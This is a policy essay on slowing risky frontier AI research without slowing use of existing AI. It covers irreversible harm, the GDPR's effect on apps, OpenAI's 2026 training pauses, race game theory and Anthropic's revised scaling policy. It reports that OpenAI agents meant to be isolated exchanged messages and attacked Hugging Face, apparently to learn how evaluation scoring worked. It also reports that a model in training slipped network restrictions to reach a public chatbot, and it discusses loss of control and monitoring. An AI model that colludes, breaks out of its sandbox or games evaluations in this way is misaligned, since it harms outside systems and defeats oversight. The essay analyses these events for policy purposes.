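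A government that waits for more evidence loses time and learns little if developers keep safety incidents private. The Institute for Progress notes that neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems in July 2026.

Real policies are usually a matter of degree, which makes the mathematical case for holding back less clear-cut. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, that case applies more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to accept lower benefits now in exchange for higher ones later.

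### What "irreversible" means

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turned the economists' result into advice for regulators: when they don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. This advice is of little use without a definition of "irreversible", because every loss is in some sense permanent. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back.

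Some harms are physically permanent, such as a death or, so far, the extinction of a species. Others are reversible in principle but too expensive to undo, and Sunstein sees this kind of irreversibility as a matter of degree. People can replant a forest, for instance, if they have enough money and several generations to do it.

People have the physical means to reverse a third group of harms, but their political institutions will not do it. Sunstein's example comes from an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on a law that requires US agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer reasoned that officials rarely tear down a project once it is built, so a late study changes nothing even if its findings are damning.

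Money may also not make up for what people have lost. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but not enough. A death is usually such a loss, because compensation can be paid but isn't enough.

Not every irreversible harm justifies special precautions. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth. The Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible" damage is too broad, since it would include the tooth. IFP requires harm to be both serious and irreversible, which excludes trivial permanent losses but also excludes a very costly cyberattack from which everyone recovers.

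### Five AI cases

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could not recall the copies. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, but whether it causes irreversible harm depends on what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous as companies fix those flaws, whereas instructions for making a virus stay dangerous until there is a defence against that virus. The option-value argument applies to the act of publishing, because it removes the developer's option to delete the weights later.

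An engineered pandemic is the clearest case of irreversible harm. The deaths are permanent, and the disease may be too, since people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. We don't know how much AI adds to the danger. IFP cites research in which existing models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Producing and spreading a dangerous virus takes more than these abilities, so the results make the harm more plausible but don't show how probable it is.

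Permanent loss of control over AI systems would be irreversible because people would no longer have the means to correct it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, warns that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control if people hardly oversee the research that produces them. Nobody has observed anything like this, and people disagree about whether it can happen, but hardly anyone would dispute that it would be irreversible if it did.

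Entrenched power is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The private lead that IFP worries about might give a company a large economic advantage, or a narrower one in hacking or persuasion. Great corporate power has often been reversible. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which had dominated the country's oil industry for decades. The court could do this because it was still more powerful than the company. GovAI fears that a decisive lead in AI could erode such checks, both within states and between them. If courts, voters and rival firms could no longer restrain whoever held the lead, the harm would be locked in politically, even though it wouldn't be physically permanent.

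The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, was serious but contained. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026 and also took over one of the company's own computing clusters. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

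The victims of such an attack can change passwords and rebuild servers, though nobody can make stolen data secret again. OpenAI could also switch the agents off, so the harm was largely reversible. But OpenAI took a week to identify its agents, and if they had copied their own weights to outside computers in that time, the company might never have recovered every copy. IFP's criterion covers activities that *could* lead to irreversible harm, so running hundreds of skilled hacking agents in a weak test environment plausibly qualifies.

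### Caution can be irreversible too

If the government waits, it permanently loses the first-period earnings, which the example already counts. Delay can also cause other permanent losses, such as deaths before a postponed cure arrives or a permanent lead for a less careful country. In the example, releasing now is the better choice if these extra losses total more than 2.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. Companies can't recover the money they spend to comply, and a new agency acquires staff and supporters who want it to continue. The OECD warns analysts that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Sunk costs and political inflexibility favour a weaker or later policy, whereas irreversible damage favours a stronger or earlier one. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reports that in environmental policy sunk costs and inflexibility often have the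 larger effect.

"Wait until we know more" is thus ambiguous advice, because developers can use it to argue for delaying regulation and regulators can use it to argue for delaying a release. Arrow and Fisher's result supports postponing whichever step would be harder to reverse, which is sometimes the regulation. Sunstein concludes that when both sides face irreversible losses, regulators have to compare how large and how likely those losses are. That comparison requires the disputed probabilities that option value seemed to let them avoid.

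Delaying AI by a year would lose at most a year of benefits, plus whatever follows from losing a lead, while human extinction or permanent loss of control would lose all the later benefits as well. But the losses from a general delay are certain, and the catastrophe may never happen. Restricting a few dangerous activities is easier to defend than a general halt, because it gives up much less if the danger is imaginary.

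Keeping options open can also be a mistake. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would make a bad choice later. A government that plans to decide on AI limits later may find that competition with China, or lobbying, has made them impossible. It might do better to commit now to a trigger for imposing limits, though it would then have less flexibility if the trigger turns out to be badly chosen.

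### Who would identify the dangerous activities, and how?

IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing office, to write the guidelines after taking public comments from domestic and foreign AI companies, chip makers such as Nvidia, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo. The guidelines would set risk thresholds, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and recommend less risky lines of research to developers. IFP expects precise thresholds to make agreement easier. Someone who believes AI progress will never become dangerously fast can accept a limit on dangerously fast progress, because she doesn't expect it to restrict anything.

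IFP has not decided what should count as a dangerous activity, and it leaves open whether to single out research above a certain speed or research into particular capabilities. GovAI lists both kinds of measure. One would limit how fast capabilities grow, and the other would monitor individual high-stakes experiments, with the option of shutting them down. Monitoring fits IFP's first criterion better, because a general speed limit would also slow harmless research.

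The other gap is that IFP doesn't suggest how probable an outcome must be to count as one that "could" happen. Almost any frontier training run could lead to an engineered pandemic through some chain of events, such as a theft of the weights followed by an attack years later. The criterion would cover nearly every AI system if officials accepted any chain they can imagine, but only what has already gone wrong if they demanded proof. They need a minimum probability somewhere between these extremes.

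IFP says the guidelines are mainly useful for planning for the "day after" a sudden rise in capabilities. Officials could use the same exercise to test whether a harm is irreversible. For each activity, they would describe a realistic failure, then say who would repair the damage, how, and how long it would take. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, they could say that the company would shut the system down and change the passwords, but they could name nobody who could repair the damage once weights had spread across thousands of private computers. The test would still need people who understand the systems, and many of them work for the companies whose research it might restrict.

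### Harm that builds up in small steps

Some writers think the worst outcome could arrive without any single dangerous activity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance and economic disruption each weaken society a little, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

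*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related process. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need them as workers and customers, which gives ordinary people influence even apart from elections. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. At first, an office that replaces its clerks can hire them back. Once every office has done so and nobody trains clerks any more, going back is very expensive, and an organisation that tries it alone falls behind its competitors. The overall change may therefore be irreversible even though each step was reversible when it was taken.

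If the early steps of a gradual change do visible damage, people can stop before the later ones. This possibility weakens claims that collapse is inevitable, but it depends on somebody measuring the total damage and having the power to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power along the way.

Officials could also assess the steps together. From 1978, regulations for the environmental law that Breyer was interpreting directed agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions". IFP's first criterion allows a similar approach to AI, but in practice the criterion would lead officials to examine development activities one at a time. Much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear consists instead of ordinary firms adopting existing AI, which governments should speed up under IFP's second criterion. A government that takes gradual disempowerment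 seriously can still measure how far people are losing influence, since measuring restricts nobody, but the five criteria would give it little support for acting on the results.

### Harms that AI already causes

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors raised a different objection in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. They argued that fears about hypothetical future systems draw attention away from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

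There is some evidence against the claim about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic AI risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time, which is scarcer than the public's attention.

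Governments can put irreversible harms first and still address present ones. They can observe present harms such as fraud or biased hiring software, estimate how common they are and change the rules when a remedy fails, so ordinary law and cost-benefit analysis suit these harms reasonably well. The case for acting before the evidence is in applies to harms that would be impossible to correct later. Some present harms meet that condition for the people who suffer them, for instance when a faulty medical AI system causes a death. Such a death differs from a pandemic in its scale and because regulators can still learn from it in time to protect the next patient.

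## Can dangerous development be limited without slowing the use of existing AI?

A government can limit the training of new models and leave existing ones in service, at least for a while. This gets harder over time because developers use the same chips to train new models and serve customers, and customers' payments help pay for training.

### Training, release and use

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights until it performs well. One important method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The developer then releases the model by either giving customers access to it on the developer's own computers or publishing the weights. People and firms then use the model for tasks ranging from drafting letters to reading X-rays.

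A developer's staff and AI agents use a new model before its release. Much automated AI R&D happens during this internal use, so a rule that covered only released products would not cover that work.

Lawmakers can regulate training, internal use and release separately. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls on California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. For internal use, the Institute for Progress points to the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026. It would require reports on models with a demonstrated ability to materially speed up AI research, even if they are never released to customers. A compulsory safety test before launch would apply to the release stage.

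Governments have the most experience with rules on how AI is used. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading.

Other measures fall on every stage at once, as New York's pause on permits for the largest new data centres does.

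### Use lags far behind capability

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, and adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. For example, a model that can diagnose a disease can't help patients until a clinic uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve suddenly.

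They also think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. If they are right, a government has little reason to restrict development. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this view, because it involved unreleased models and no customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first explanation for slow adoption is safety. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet. Such errors are harder to find in complicated models. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will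 do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on American productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing the steam engine. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

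Some products have to learn from the real world, which also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because developers could expand practice on public roads only as far as safety allowed.

Surveys from 2026 support the claim that use is shallow, though their estimates of how many firms use AI differ. The US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. The Bureau has reworded its question, which may account for part of the rise. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026)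 reports averages over six surveys of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure: 69% of firms used AI, according to a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

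The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These firms are probably keener on AI than most, so full integration is probably even rarer among small firms in general.

Health care fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. They expect safety concerns to hold adoption back, but 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses. However, the Census figure counts any use, so a clinic that uses a chatbot to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses AI to diagnose patients.

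If firms have hardly begun to use the models they already have, a temporary slowdown in frontier development would cost the economy less than the capabilities of the newest models suggest. Governments could also gain only so much by removing rules on use, since the main obstacles are often habits, skills and doubts about reliability. Some delays are useful too. Hospitals would have been better off waiting for an independent test of Epic's tool, so IFP's second criterion makes sense only if it means avoiding needless obstacles to diffusion, not avoiding every safety check.

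### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and gives some idea of the harm a rule on use can do. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

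Their model explains why the law affected old and new apps differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects an app to earn 100 and cost 90 to build. The law raises the cost to 97 and cuts revenue by 5, because the developer can no longer use people's data as freely for advertising. The app would now earn 95 and cost 97, so the developer doesn't build it. An identical app that already exists stays in the store, because its owner only has to spend 7 on compliance to keep earning 95. The owner of an old app that earned 10 would have to spend 7 to keep earning 5, so she withdraws it.

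Many of the withdrawn apps had few users and were probably worthless. But developers can't tell beforehand which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit that users get from apps, beyond what they pay, by 32%.

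In a separate survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

The 32% estimate is less certain than the fall in the number of apps because it comes from a model of the market. It also leaves out any gains in privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, but that trend began before the law. The researchers had trouble finding apps for comparison because the law covers any firm in the world that handles EU residents' data. This would make it hard to separate the law's effect from that of any other change in the app store in the same months.

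Little of this applies to a rule that covers only the training of frontier models. The GDPR imposed costs on the makers of an enormous number of finished products, while a rule on frontier training would impose them on a handful of developers. A company that sells a tax assistant built on an existing model would have nothing new to comply with. The rule wouldn't cause a similar wave of withdrawals, because it wouldn't make any existing product more expensive to keep in service.

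The result about new apps is more relevant. If researchers can't predict which experiments will prove useful, a limit on research also stops some that would have been very valuable. This is a reason to define the restricted research narrowly, but it concerns future AI rather than the existing AI that the second criterion protects.

The EU's AI Act is a closer match to the GDPR, because its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" uses such as software for hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that rules on high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". The EU has postponed these duties. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards firms need in order to comply were not ready. That is a reason to write standards before setting deadlines, but it doesn't show how much the duties would have reduced adoption. The duties may also have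 an effect before they apply, since the model by Janßen and colleagues implies that announcing a law can discourage new products before it takes effect.

Six in ten American small businesses also feared that differing state laws on privacy and AI would raise their litigation and compliance costs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce survey summarised in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber lobbies for business, and this result measures fears rather than actual losses. In the same survey, the share of small businesses using AI rose by eight points to 66%, so the worry has not stopped adoption, though it may have slowed it.

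### How IFP would shift resources

IFP's preferred form of pacing tries to protect diffusion by moving resources instead of leaving them idle. It would work roughly like this:

1. CAISI's guidelines set thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research.
2. If a developer crosses a threshold, officials consider whether to act.
3. If they do, they give companies incentives to move chips and staff away from the risky activity.
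4. Some of these resources go to running existing models for customers and building new applications. IFP's example of an application is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
5. The rest go to making AI models safer and to resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. If this work succeeds, automated research can continue.

Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as jumps like the one to Claude Mythos did not come every day.

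Shifting a small share of chips can make a large difference to safety research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and divides them as in Gan's model, with 50,000 for making models more capable, 5,000 for safety and 45,000 for customers. If it moves 10,000 chips out of capability research, 6,000 to customers and 4,000 to safety, capability research loses 20% of its chips, customers gain 13%, and safety research gains 80%.

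A developer left to choose would probably put its resources into serving customers, because they pay. If officials only discourage risky research, the result may therefore be more chatbots but little more safety. IFP lists as an open question whether the government should try to influence where the resources go.

It is also uncertain how much the extra chips for customers would speed up diffusion. They could lower prices and ease limits on use, which would help firms that already rely heavily on AI. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a typical hospital or factory lacks staff who know how to use an AI system and evidence that it is reliable, and more chips would provide neither. Engineers who moved from training models to adapting them for particular industries might help more, if they had the right skills.

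### How far can the stages be kept apart?

Developers pay for training partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors, who expect more revenue later. A rule that drove customers away would therefore leave less money for research too. But this link also works against IFP's plan, because a developer that moves chips from research to customers earns more and can spend the money on a larger training run the following year. Unless the threshold still applies then, the plan may only postpone the research. That could be enough if people used the time to make the research safer.

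IFP wants CAISI's guidelines to include plans for keeping the companies commercially viable. Such plans make the companies more likely to cooperate, and also leave them able to pay for the next round of research.

Better models also lead to wider use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably, which has kept firms from using agents even for jobs such as booking travel, where mistakes cost money. Some of those firms are waiting for a better model, and a limit on training would make them wait longer. This delay doesn't count against such a limit under the second criterion, which protects only existing capabilities, but it does under the third, because the firms would have waited longer for no reason if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

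It is unclear which AI counts as "existing". A model that a developer has trained but not released already exists, and the developer may be using it every day. A government that delays its release slows the spread of an existing capability, even though customers lose nothing they already had.

It is also hard to tell what a chip is doing. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the model is answering a patient's question or designing the next model. IFP suggests that simple power meters on data centres could help distinguish training from inference. Large training runs use more power in total and produce coordinated peaks, while inference can draw power more evenly. A developer could disguise one as the other, though probably at some cost.

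Even an accurate meter reading might show that a company had stopped training, but not whether its remaining computation served customers or AI agents doing research, because both use inference. Officials would also need other methods, such as spot checks on the computation or trusted AI systems that inspect a company's records without revealing them. Fist and colleagues report that none of this technology is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on it. They warn that without it, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, since a full stop would be easier to check than a selective one.

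### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The pauses provide limited evidence about whether a developer can slow training while still serving customers. Nobody designed them as experiments, and most of the information about them comes from OpenAI.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused Astra's development and told the White House it would delay the release.

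OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first pause. For two weeks, the company stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release while it better isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Everything OpenAI lists as stopped is research or training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

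OpenAI also did some of what IFP recommends. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety and moved its safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. But OpenAI made these choices itself after an accident, not because it had crossed a threshold set by a government.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large RL run on 28 August after this pause, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after a training run that used more than 100,000 chips.

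Customers who had only older models kept them, so in that sense OpenAI slowed development without slowing existing use, but the safeguards did affect users of the new model. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers, so many people who defend computer systems couldn't use them either. It also warned that its automatic checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

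Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring in its research takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. At that rate, if 10,000 chips are running monitored models, the company needs roughly 2,000 more for monitoring, and those chips can't serve customers.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

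The pause probably didn't apply to customers, although the wording could include them, since they use these models with tools all the time. The pause ended on 1 October, and later that month OpenAI announced that it had resumed RL training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If the company resumed only internal inference, that was presumably the only inference it had stopped. The company's figure of 11 days counts from the incident. The wider pause was shorter, since OpenAI decided on it later and announced it around 25 September.

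OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers have since published a corrected version. The halt in development therefore made some existing software safer, which benefits even people who doubt that AI will ever be catastrophic.

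These pauses were too short to test the financial connection between training and use. A company can live on its existing products for two weeks, but it might lose customers and investors after a year without a better model, especially if its rivals kept training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up releasing models on different schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so longer interruptions may come.

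OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It also did not say how many chips the pauses freed, or whether those chips went to customers, to safety research or stood idle. IFP recommends that companies publish how they divide their computing power between different kinds of training, other research and customers. It would keep this voluntary because it thinks the law should compel disclosure only about risk management. But a government that wanted to control the pace of research by moving chips would need the same figures to check that they had moved, so voluntary publication would hardly be enough once a threshold had been crossed.

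## How can rules avoid penalising the more careful developers and countries?

The Institute for Progress doesn't argue separately for its fourth criterion, but its account of how developers might lose control of AI suggests an argument. Competitive pressure could lead companies to invest in capabilities rather than in monitoring and control, which would make accidents like the Hugging Face attack more likely. A rule that sets careful companies back adds to this pressure and may even make them less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, found that falling behind led people to develop unsafely.

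### Why haste pays

An invented game shows how the pressure works. Two developers each choose care or haste. Care means testing and securing a model before moving on. Each cell gives the payoff of the developer choosing the row, then its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 2, 2 | −5, 8 |
| Haste | 8, −5 | 1, 1 |

A developer that rushes gets a payoff of 8 rather than 2 if its rival is careful, and 1 rather than −5 if its rival rushes too. Each developer gains 6 by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that follows a voluntary code while its rival ignores it gets −5.

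A government can change the outcome by fining those who rush. Once the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) exceeds 6, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 24.

Rewards for care reduce the penalty needed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), mentions a "trust premium": a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and skilled staff. If that is worth 3 to a careful developer, an expected penalty above 3 is enough. Burdens that fall only on careful developers increase the penalty needed. If paperwork lowers a careful developer's payoff by 1 and doesn't affect a hasty one's, the penalty must exceed 7, and the paperwork also cancels everything the two would gain from both being careful.

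### When a disaster would ruin both

The game leaves out the possibility that rushing destroys the winner too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why.

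In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for ever. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

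If the danger is small compared with the growth in profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone loses profits and leaves the danger in place. The need for both to stop isn't a serious obstacle when each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other is rational. Past a certain point, a firm would choose to stop even if it were the only one still going, so the first firm to stop can count on the other to follow.

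Trust matters because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. In the numerical example behind Fudenberg and Koh's charts, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing for ever is worth about 1.2, and stopping while the rival races on is worth about 0.7. If both firms think it likely enough that the other will never stop, neither stops. The danger then never ends, so disaster is certain eventually.

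With intermediate trust, stopping together and racing forever are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect each other to do. With high trust, endless racing between two rational firms is unlikely but can still happen. If the odds that a rival is rational are three times the threshold for high trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most one in nine.

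Better monitoring can make stopping harder. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop racing on a certain date. Each can keep its word or continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. When the firms are slow to learn what each other is doing, waiting for proof is very dangerous, so keeping the agreement can be the better choice. If they learn sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so both wait for proof and neither stops. If they learn sooner still, one firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

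In the example, a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average if development continues. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that the other is rational. An agreed stop can work if news of it takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every outcome ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 units, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile.

This warning against mediocre monitoring applies only in a narrow range. By the model's formulas, faster news does this damage in the example only if each firm thinks there is about a 7% to 12% chance that the other is rational. Above that range, better monitoring never hurts. If the danger were milder, the firms would need more trust to stop.

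Real developers can resume after a pause, as OpenAI did, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, firms can change their speed at any moment, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading AI model is ahead of safety research. Firms hold back without government intervention if the danger is great enough, and race if it is small. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

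In the model, two profit-seeking firms would keep racing despite a 4% annual chance of catastrophe, because they count only their own lost profits. This assumes that safety research advances at half the top speed of development and that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year while they race. Holding back together is then worth more to them than racing only if the danger is at least about 5% a year. A government that cares about everyone else would want them to hold back at a much lower level of danger.

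### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has changed its own safety policy for a similar reason. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

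Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

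The new promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead on a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The July 2026 edition still has an appendix on competitors.

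A conditional promise like this can work better than an unconditional one. In the game, if a developer is careful whatever its rival does, the rival can get 8 by being hasty. If the developer will be careful only when its rival is, the rival gets 2 for care and 1 for haste, so it should choose care. But each developer must believe the other's promise and be able to check how the other behaves. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Because Anthropic requires evidence about *all* relevant competitors, a single hasty company could also release it from the second promise.

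The case for the change is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that earns more by continuing. The argument that a pause would make the world less safe holds only if a frontier developer does enough good with its position to outweigh the danger it adds, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Measuring risk against competitors

The earlier pledge already had an exception. In October 2024, Anthropic had given itself permission to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

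A company might argue that protecting its model achieves little if a terrorist can already use a rival's unprotected one. To rely on this argument, the company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

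The last condition often fails too. A terrorist may not know which model is the least protected, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

Standards could fall suddenly, when one company lowers its safeguards and the others follow, or so gradually that nobody notices. If ten successive decisions each raise the total risk by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher. OpenAI's framework has some protection against this, because OpenAI says it will publicly acknowledge any reduction and keep its safeguards stricter than those of the competitor it is responding to. OpenAI therefore can't become the least careful developer this way, but it can still lower its safeguards in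 response to the least careful developer.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about a collective weakening of standards. It adds that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and don't make clear who has the final say. Competitors can hardly rely on such vague commitments when deciding whether to hold back themselves.

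### Binding duties and honest reporting

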